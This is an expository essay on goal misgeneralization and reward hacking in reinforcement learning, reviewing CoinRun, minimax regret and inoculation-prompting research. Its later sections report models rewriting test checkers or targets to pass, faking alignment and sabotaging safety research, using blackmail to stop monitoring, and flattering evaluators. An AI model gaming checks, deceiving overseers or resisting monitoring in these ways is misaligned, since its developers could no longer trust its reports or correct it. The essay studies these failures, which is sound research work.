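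In all of these explanations, the result depends on the starting model. A reward set by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so it cannot have taught Qwen to write code or recall an answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds the same dependence in a more controlled setting, where two starting models trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards changed by different amounts.

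An informative reward can counteract the prior. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, Qwen at first wrote more code, then gradually less as it became better at solving problems in words. The prior had the most influence when the reward did not favor one method over another, as with the coin and the wall.

These experiments measured accuracy and habits such as writing code, which are not goals. Studies of reward hacking come a little closer to measuring goals. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a flawed reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Llama may have been less able to find the exploit rather than less inclined to use it. Either way, the same flaw in a reward can be harmless for one model and change the behavior of another.

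### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing behavior more frequent, pretraining limits what an agent can become. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts is right.

A model might solve problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Reinforcement learning might then raise the success rate on A to 95% and lower the rate on B to 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

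Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved on another benchmark and found sound reasoning for 24. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, did let a model solve new problems.

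Several replies report cases where reinforcement learning enabled models to solve problems they had previously failed in many attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of test problems in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained an image-reading model to navigate mazes. Before training, the model never solved mazes of five or more steps, even with up to 512 attempts, but afterward it could handle about six steps. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, so a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide new abilities.

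A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still succeed on a later one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. The dispute is therefore about what a model can reach with a realistic amount of practice.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve a 30-step problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in five attempts. The model can then regularly solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) similarly suggests that training first strengthens options that are already likely and, if it continues long enough, may also strengthen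 good ones that were initially unlikely.

I think the evidence best supports the view that pretraining strongly affects where reinforcement learning starts and which behavior it strengthens first, but does not set a fixed limit on ability. Most of this evidence comes from small models and fairly short training runs. Pretraining also seems to give a model a head start on some goals, since behavior that a model never tries cannot earn reward. A new ability built from familiar steps could serve whichever goal those steps already served, but none of these experiments tested which goal that was.

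### AlphaZero and the weakest prior

Language models are a poor test of the reward-is-enough hypothesis because they acquire so many abilities from human text. AlphaZero is a much better test because its network began with random weights and learned from games against itself, without human examples. *Learning to Play* (2026) emphasizes that one architecture learned chess, shogi and Go, and that AlphaZero did not exploit the symmetries of the Go board.

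AlphaZero had to learn which chess positions were worth examining, rather than rely on speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it played. Its designers still supplied the rules, the search procedure and the form of the network, so it did have a prior, though a weak one.

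With so little built into AlphaZero, training has to separate winning from goals that merely go along with it. Self-play keeps producing situations that do this, without anyone having to think of them. For example, a beginner at chess often wins by capturing pieces, so "capture as many pieces as possible" is a plausible proxy goal. But as AlphaZero improves, so does its opponent, which learns to offer pieces as bait. A program that always took them would lose games, and each loss would count against the proxy.

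The reward is also exact, and AlphaZero cannot tamper with it as Cohen's agent could with the camera. The rules of chess define a win, and no legal move can change the program that applies them. AlphaZero also uses the rules when it plays, because its search can follow a line of moves to the end of the game and score the result. The network therefore does not have to learn the whole goal, since part of it is written into the program. The board and the rules are the same in use as in training, so there is no equivalent of a white pebble that appears only after training ends.

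Even in chess, the reward leaves some ambiguity. In a winning position, several moves may lead to certain victory, and the reward does not favor any of them. Ordinary games also cannot show whether the network has learned to seek wins or to seek checkmate. Testing this would require rules under which the player who gives checkmate loses. AlphaZero's search would score finished games correctly under those rules, but without retraining, its network would probably still guide the search toward checkmate. This ambiguity does no harm as long as people use AlphaZero only for ordinary chess, where every checkmate is a win.

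## How training environments and curricula select between goals

AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it, so self-play kept producing games in which winning required different moves from capturing pieces. Most training environments have no such opponent. Instead, someone chooses the levels or writes a program to generate them, which determines how often two candidate goals conflict during training.

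### Coins, keys and a wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments to show the consequences in trained networks. The experiments used Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates a new layout for every level, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, has to get past monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained it on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, which makes this a case of goal misgeneralization.

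An agent that heads right will hit many coins by accident, so its raw score can look respectable. In a later replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained this way reached the coin in 59% of the test levels. An untrained program that only moved and jumped to the right reached it in 55.5%.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, keeping the reward function the same in every run. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin in the tests, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

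In another game, the agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it encountered them more often than it received rewards.

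In one experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the learning algorithm.

PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, trains a policy (the actor) together with a critic that predicts the return from each situation. Training compares the actual return with that prediction, much as REINFORCE compares it with the baseline b. In CoinRun, the critic predicted much higher returns at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

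To test whether the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's prediction peaked just to the left of the wall, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two had learned different proxies from the same reward and levels. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. A developer who used the critic's predictions to infer what the agent pursued would therefore have been mistaken.

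### Following the wrong guide

Langosco and colleagues designed their levels to produce these failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one in an agent that another team had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a 3D world in an order that changed every episode. It received a reward for visiting the right sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after the bot left.

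Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy.

The agent received its past rewards as an observation, so it could in principle have detected the penalties and stopped following. A network that had learned to seek reward, like the one with memory that switched levers, would have stopped. This is some evidence that giving an agent its rewards as an input does not make reward its goal.

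When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Because it was stuck, it collected far fewer penalties than when it followed the anti-expert. The anti-expert could lead the agent into so many penalties only because the agent was good at navigating.

Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test to separate the two kinds of failure. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some reward with how well it fits a rule of action that has no goal. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old position and 7% for one that broke down when it started from a new square. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

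### How rare the conflicts can be

Two percent was enough in CoinRun, but the experiment does not show why, or whether 2% would be enough elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the question mathematically. Its running example is a mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

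They classify each level by what can happen if an agent pursues the proxy as well as possible:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every best policy for the proxy is also a best policy for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some best policy for the proxy falls short of the best return for the intended goal by more than C.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing between the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, because the same shortest path leads to both. Moving the cheese elsewhere usually makes the maze distinguishing, since a mouse that seeks the corner can go there and stay without reaching the cheese.

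Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are C-distinguishing, and a fraction β of the levels the agent meets in use. The rest are non-distinguishing, and every return lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary training aims for the highest average return J over the training levels, and in practice gets within some margin ε of the best possible average J*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and satisfies both

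J(π) ≥ J* − ε in training, and

J(π) < J* − βC in use.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its training average falls by at most α.

For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the margin is 0.02, and C is 0.8. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score in training, which is within the margin, so it passes. If every level in use is distinguishing, the mouse loses more than 0.8 per level, so it averages less than 0.2 if the best possible average is 1.

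More thorough training could exclude this mouse. It loses more than 0.008 on average in training (1% of 0.8), so a margin of 0.005 would rule it out.

Like the reward-is-enough hypothesis, the result is an existence claim. It shows that a badly behaved policy can succeed in training, but not whether training would find that policy rather than an equally successful one that goes to the cheese. That depends on the agent's prior.

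### Choosing levels by regret

An agent's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the agent gets. The mouse that goes to the corner has almost no average regret in training but high regret in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider a different objective, minimax expected regret, which favors the policy with the smallest expected regret when an adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximizes that regret.

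If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy that comes within ε of this has

regret ≤ ε for every mix of levels,

and therefore

J(π) ≥ J* − ε in use, whatever levels the agent meets there.

With a margin of 0.02, the mouse loses at most 0.02 in use, compared with more than 0.8 under ordinary training. A mouse that went to the corner would fail the test, because the adversary could choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

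This result covers every policy that passes, which is the kind of assurance the pebble company lacked. But it covers only the levels the adversary can choose, and it allows any proxy that loses less than ε.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose hidden information makes a regret of 0.3 unavoidable in some mix of levels. An agent with the same regret elsewhere has no incentive to improve there, so the guarantee permits a loss of up to 0.32 in use, even where the agent could have avoided all of it.

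The adversary has to select levels for high regret rather than low return. An adversary that selects for low return can choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in their cheese-in-the-corner game, unsolvable mazes usually made up about 80% of the levels the adversary kept, and ordinary levels about 18%. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has a regret of 0, so maximizing regret does not favor it.

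### Three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. For ordinary training, they used domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed mix.

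| Grid world | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on levels that did not distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and pursued the proxy on the others. Two of the three worlds needed several times the 2% that had helped so much in CoinRun, so developers cannot rely on a standard share of distinguishing levels.

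The threshold also depends on how the network's input represents the two objects. In Cheese on a Dish, the input had six channels for the dish and only one for the cheese. When each had one channel, ordinary training worked fairly well even with small shares of distinguishing levels. Longer training helped a little. With a share of 1 in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

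The regret-based methods approximate the adversary with a store of levels. The simpler one samples levels from the usual mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones, for example by moving a wall. If an agent goes to the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so they accumulate in the store even when they are rare in the usual mix. Neither method requires anyone to specify the proxy. The extra sampling roughly doubled training time.

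In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked with a share of 1%, and some worked with much less. ACCEL performed well in all three worlds at every share above zero when a program solved each level to calculate regret exactly.

Real developers rarely have such a program, because they would have to know the best possible return in every situation. They can instead estimate that return from the best one the agent has ever achieved in the level. Suppose a level has three chests, and an agent that prioritizes keys has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0, though it could have opened two more. The method then doesn't select the level, even though training on it would have corrected the agent. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

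The methods also depend on the adversary having distinguishing levels to choose, whether those levels are in the original mix or created by edits. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL succeeded without any distinguishing levels in the original mix. But the researchers chose to allow those edits, so they had already recognized that the cheese's position might matter.

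### Would a rich enough environment solve the problem?

Silver and colleagues expect intelligence to come from rich environments. One could hope that the right goal comes with it, since an agent trained in enough different situations should have encountered the ones where each proxy for that goal fails.

Some experiments support this. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earns a reward for apples and a penalty when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and learned to stop collecting shields in them. In Shah and colleagues' own CoinRun experiment, the coin's position varied within the last 20% of the level, and the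 agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Variety in a training environment can make an agent more capable without rewarding one possible goal over another. Procgen's levels varied enough for the CoinRun agent to handle unfamiliar terrain, but it still ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the conditions for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that has only memorized a sequence of moves cannot competently pursue any goal in an unfamiliar one.

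A richer environment can even make conflicts between goals rarer. Suppose a company has 1,000 levels, 20 of which have the coin away from the wall. It adds 9,000 levels with new monsters and terrain, all with the coin at the wall. The agent will learn to handle more situations, but the share of levels where the goals conflict falls from 2% to 0.2%.

The company could also vary the coin's position in the new levels, if it thought to do so. Shah and colleagues see anticipating every relevant kind of diversity as a core difficulty. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. The assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what Alice prefers, in which case it would keep booking them after she asked for video calls. Every training environment holds many such features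 fixed, including the absence of a major war.

The reward must also be correct in situations where the goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in these distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate.

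A system in that position could be pursuing correct answers or convincing ones. These goals conflict when a wrong answer would convince the evaluator and the right one would not, and the evaluator then rewards the wrong answer. Training on more questions of this kind would strengthen the proxy goal of convincing the evaluator. Choosing the questions by regret would strengthen it further, because this would favor questions on which the agent was not yet convincing enough. Cohen's camera example has the same problem, since the reward follows the camera's reading whenever that differs from the number on the box.

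Better feedback on intermediate steps might help. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, notes that models trained to score each step of a solution can expose errors before the final answer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a judge can check each step separately. This evidence does not show that such scoring can detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective through a long series of individually reasonable steps.

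### Supplying the missing information

Researchers have also tried to correct a proxy goal without a reward for the new situations. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze. They showed GPT-4 examples of the agent's behavior and asked how the agent's goal might generalize badly. The agent's inability to tell the cheese from its location appeared in 80% of GPT-4's answers.

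They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs. From about 1,800 comparisons, they trained a model to predict which runs GPT-4 preferred, and used its predictions as the reward for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. This improved the agent's behavior in seven settings where the cheese moved a little within a region near the corner during training. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner, because going to the cheese and going to the corner then earned the same reward.

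Armstrong and colleagues added new situations instead. Their program recorded the start of 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, without rewards, and compared them with the original training levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent reached the coin in 72% of test levels, up from 59%. With no human choice, an agent that maximized the average of both candidates reached it in 65%.

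One well-chosen question can therefore supply much of what the training levels left out. But the evidence comes from one game and from a company's paper about its own proprietary algorithm. The program also had to produce the right candidate before anyone could choose it. A pebble company that saw only "round" and "smooth" as candidates could not use the answer to rule out "grey".

### Language models

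Examples in a prompt can leave a goal ambiguous, just as training levels can. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked dialogues in which it evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and Gopher asked the user for each value before it answered. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although its instructions were to give the expression's value once it knew all the variables. A single example without unknowns would have distinguished this behavior from the intended one.

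Other apparent cases in language models are harder to interpret. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative because its training contained few harmful requests. But the people who judged its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice. In that case the feedback was flawed, and the model generalized correctly from it.

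Theory has been easier to extend beyond games than experiments have. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization for agents in general and proves that many training methods risk it whenever the training environment doesn't distinguish between two substantially different goals. The proof again shows that the failure is possible, but doesn't estimate how often it happens. Shah and colleagues say their examples also give little information about its frequency, because they designed many of them to fail.

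### Would continued learning correct the agent?

Another reply is that none of this matters for an agent that never stops learning. If training lacked white pebbles, the agent will meet some after deployment, lose reward by ignoring them, and change. The example with a coin weight and a wall weight supports this, since a single success with the coin on the left was enough to make the program favor the coin.

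Shah and colleagues studied an agent that learns continually in a grid world, where it gets a reward for each tree it chops. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to chop fewer when they are scarce. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better at it always increased its reward. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fit its experience until it became skilled enough to cut down nearly every tree.

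The agent then cut down the trees in most of the 256 copies of the world where it was running, and received almost no reward for a long time. During that period, it learned to leave trees standing when few remained, and both the trees and its reward recovered. Continued learning corrected the agent's goal, but only after it had cut down the trees.

The trees recovered only because a few could grow back even on empty ground. When Shah and colleagues removed this regrowth, the agent still drove the trees to extinction, and nothing it learned afterward could bring them back. Leike and Hutter's result that agents eventually learn to act optimally also applies only where no mistake is permanent.

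The total loss during correction depends on how many mistakes the agent makes before it changes and how much is lost with each one. If a pebble collector needs 50 mistakes to learn that white pebbles count, and each mistake loses one pebble, the company loses 50 pebbles. If the same policy controls 1,000 collectors and the company updates it once a day, they might all make the same mistake many times before the first update. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* similarly warns that in long tasks, a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

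Correction also requires someone to keep measuring the right reward after training and using it to change the policy. The agent that followed the anti-expert could observe every penalty, but no one was updating its weights. Many systems work where nobody can score each action, which is often why people delegate the work to them.

Continued learning is least effective against deceptive alignment. A deceptive agent would behave exactly as intended while people could correct it, so its rewards would show no error for the training algorithm to fix.

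## Experiments that keep the rewarded behavior fixed and change the training context

Adding levels with the coin away from the wall changes which behavior earns reward. Researchers can test more directly whether reward determines what a model learns by rewarding the same behavior in two training runs and changing something else, such as the instructions the model reads. If the two models then act differently in a new situation, reward alone cannot explain the difference.

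Suppose the pebble company trains two collectors on beaches where the quickest way to earn points is to take pebbles from a neighbor's pile. Both learn to do this, but only the second collector's beach has a sign giving the neighbor's permission. On a new beach with no sign, the first collector may take pebbles from any pile it finds, while the second may leave the piles alone, even though both behaved the same way in training and earned the same reward.

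Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, using a sentence in the prompt instead of the sign. They measure a model's dispositions, meaning how often it acts a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

### Hacking with permission

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude models on coding environments where the models could cheat. The models learned to hack the reward and then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals (Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many other kinds.

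MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained models with an extra line in the prompt that presented hacking as acceptable. These models still hacked, but the hacking no longer led to broader misalignment. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies the Anthropic team tried.

Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made the test cases wrong in 103 coding problems, so a model could pass only by cheating. It could end the program before the tests ran, or write code that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Every prompt hinted at these hacks. For some runs, they added a few sentences to the prompt, telling the model, for example, that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case".

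They then scored each model from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misalignment. In one test, the model can use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The five runs without the added sentences ended with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with the added sentences scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Both kinds of run used the same reward and produced models that hacked.

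Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute got a much less clear result in March 2026 when they trained four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. Nearly all the runs learned to hack, although the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them. But even the most misaligned of these runs averaged only 4% to 6% misalignment across six tests, mostly from the blackmail and framing scenarios.

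The institute also tried six versions of the prompt on the smallest model, with one training run each. Misalignment in the blackmail and framing scenarios was highest with the prompts meant to prevent it, but the error bars were wide. Jose and Stastny report no measurable benefit from these prompts.

The two results may not conflict. If hacking has produced little misalignment, a prompt can remove only a little, and one run per prompt could easily be too few to detect it. The institute's researchers also used a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and later concluded that a weaker penalty might have produced more misalignment. With the stronger penalty, a model often wrote ordinary reasoning about how to solve the problem and then hacked anyway. They suspect that such a model has memorized the hack, which might give it less to generalize from.

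Inoculation prompting therefore works in some setups and has not yet worked in others. One clear success is enough to show that reward need not determine a model's dispositions, but developers can't infer from it how often a sentence in the prompt will make a difference.

### Permission given in advance

Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer might prefer to teach a model that reward hacking is acceptable, instead of changing the training prompts. Jose and Stastny tested this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept the idea. It spoke well of hacking, defended it in debates, and approved of its own hacked solutions more than the original model did.

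Reinforcement learning then made it more misaligned than the model without such documents. Its scores over four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all above the highest score without the documents. The documents had already made the model more likely to use blackmail, but the rest of the misalignment appeared only after it learned to hack. Adding permission to the training prompts still worked on this model, although one version of the wording was unreliable.

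Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between hacking and bad conduct. To test this, they wrote other documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views. Models that were trained on these documents and then learned to hack adopted those views. The effect of training depended on what the model had learned earlier, as it did when random rewards improved some models and not others. The effect was also hard to predict from a model's own statements, since the model whose statements were most favorable to hacking became the most misaligned.

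### Why asking for bad behavior can prevent it

Inoculation prompting also works in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers and receives no reward. The comparison is cleaner there because researchers can use the same answers in both runs and change only the prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) did this in four settings.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, the model hacked less afterward and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four prompts, it did better than it had before training, even though every example it learned from was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write in C#, were much less effective.

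Another experiment closely resembles the grey round pebbles problem. A model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. It could learn to look for mentions of ambiance instead of judging the reviewer's opinion. After ordinary training, its ratings were much less accurate on reviews with the opposite pattern, but a training prompt that told it to rate ambiance reviews higher prevented most of the loss. With that instruction in the prompt, the model could fit the training data with less reliance on learning the pattern as a general rule.

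We can see how this might work by giving a model two weights. Its default weight d always counts toward hacking, and its request weight w counts only when the prompt asks for a hack. The probability of hacking is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(d + w))) with a request, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) without one.

Suppose d starts at −2 and w at 5. The model then hacks 12% of the time by default and 95% of the time on request. Training on one example of a hack, with a step size of 1, raises d by 1 − p:

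- **Without a request in the prompt**, d rises by 0.88, and the default rate of hacking goes from 12% to 25%.
- **With a request in the prompt**, d rises by only 0.05, and the default rate stays at about 12%.

The same training example changes the model's default behavior less when the prompt has already made the answer likely. This suggests that the prompts that best elicit a behavior should also best prevent a model from learning it, as Wichers and colleagues predicted. The correlation between the two effects was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked.

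The fifth case does not fit this pattern, because the prompts worked as inoculations even though none of them made the small Qwen model hack before training. Unrelated instructions did not work as well, which is evidence against the explanation that training attached the hacking to whatever instruction was present. The effect of wording can also be hard to predict. When a model learned to agree with users about arithmetic, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

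### Two ways to cheat at arithmetic

In the British game show *Countdown*, players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a test called *Countdown-Code* around this game. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target, and another with the program that checks its answer. It can edit both files and is rewarded if the check passes. The researchers can separately calculate whether it solved the original problem.

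In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. One model could not find a solution, so it rewrote the checking program to accept anything. Another found an expression that equals 175 and changed the target to 175. Both kinds of cheating would pass the check, so they would earn the same reward.

The difference came from earlier training. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack, and the one whose hacks they analyzed always changed the target. They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time, and its hacks always altered the checking program, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never hacked.

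The researchers also tried inoculation prompting on two Qwen models. During reinforcement learning, the prompt told each model that it could override the check, and both did so nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed that instruction after training, the hacking almost disappeared. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the behavior depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalized it.

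This also made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve fewer problems legitimately early in training, and it only partly recovered. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data worked better. The model then hardly ever hacked, and it solved about 78% of the problems. A developer who can identify the bad examples therefore has little reason to keep them and compensate with a prompt.

Without any of these precautions, the cheating spread to other programming tasks. On the HumanEval benchmark, 3% of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks before any of this training, and 38% were afterward. Most of these hacks hard-coded the answers, so the models had learned something broader than how to disable one checking program.

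### Describing the evaluator

A prompt can describe the evaluator who will judge the answer instead of asking for bad behavior. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. The value of s, between 0.5 and 1.5, represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. In some runs a label in the prompt gave the true value of s, while in others the researchers shuffled the labels so that they carried no information.

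They then tested the models with a label of 0%, meaning that the evaluator could not be swayed at all. Models trained with correct labels wrongly endorsed users' answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those trained with shuffled labels and 47.4% for the model before training. The 21.6% is an average of nine runs with very different results. In six, the model learned to use the labels, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before.

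The reward formula stayed the same, but the labels changed which policy was best, so they did more than change how the model interpreted its reward. If s is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, it averages 1, so a model without information about its value earns as much on average by agreeing with a wrong answer as by correcting it. A model with correct labels can earn more by correcting the user whenever s is below 1.

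Harris and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a second, supervised experiment. They trained models on the same politically slanted answers, with labels that either matched the slant or were shuffled. When they then asked for an unbiased answer, the model trained with correct labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, and the model trained with shuffled labels 49.4%. The original model had scored 82.0%, so correct labels only reduced the harm done by the slanted data. Claude models wrote the training answers and graded the results, which may have affected the scores.

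### Honest answers that teach hacking

If a prompt that asks for hacking can make hacked answers less harmful to train on, removing such a prompt might make honest answers more harmful to train on. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) found this effect experimentally. TurnTrout is Alex Turner, who wrote "Reward is not the optimization target".

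They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with one incorrect test case. A model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. The experiment then had three steps:

1. Ask the model for solutions, with a system prompt that tells it to pass the tests even if this requires special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten answers per problem and discard every hack, which left 146 honest examples.
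3. Train the model on these examples without the system prompt that encouraged hacking.

The model hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the same examples made it hack less.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered a workaround for the incorrect tests before writing an honest solution. Training on these examples taught the model to think about the tests without being asked, even though the answers were honest.

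GPT-4o, which did not write the examples, also hacked more after training on them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after the training. But every model hacked more than when it was trained on the same examples with the original prompt. Training on the honest answers seems to reduce hacking, while training on the reasoning seems to increase it. Which effect is larger may depend on how much the model hacked before training.

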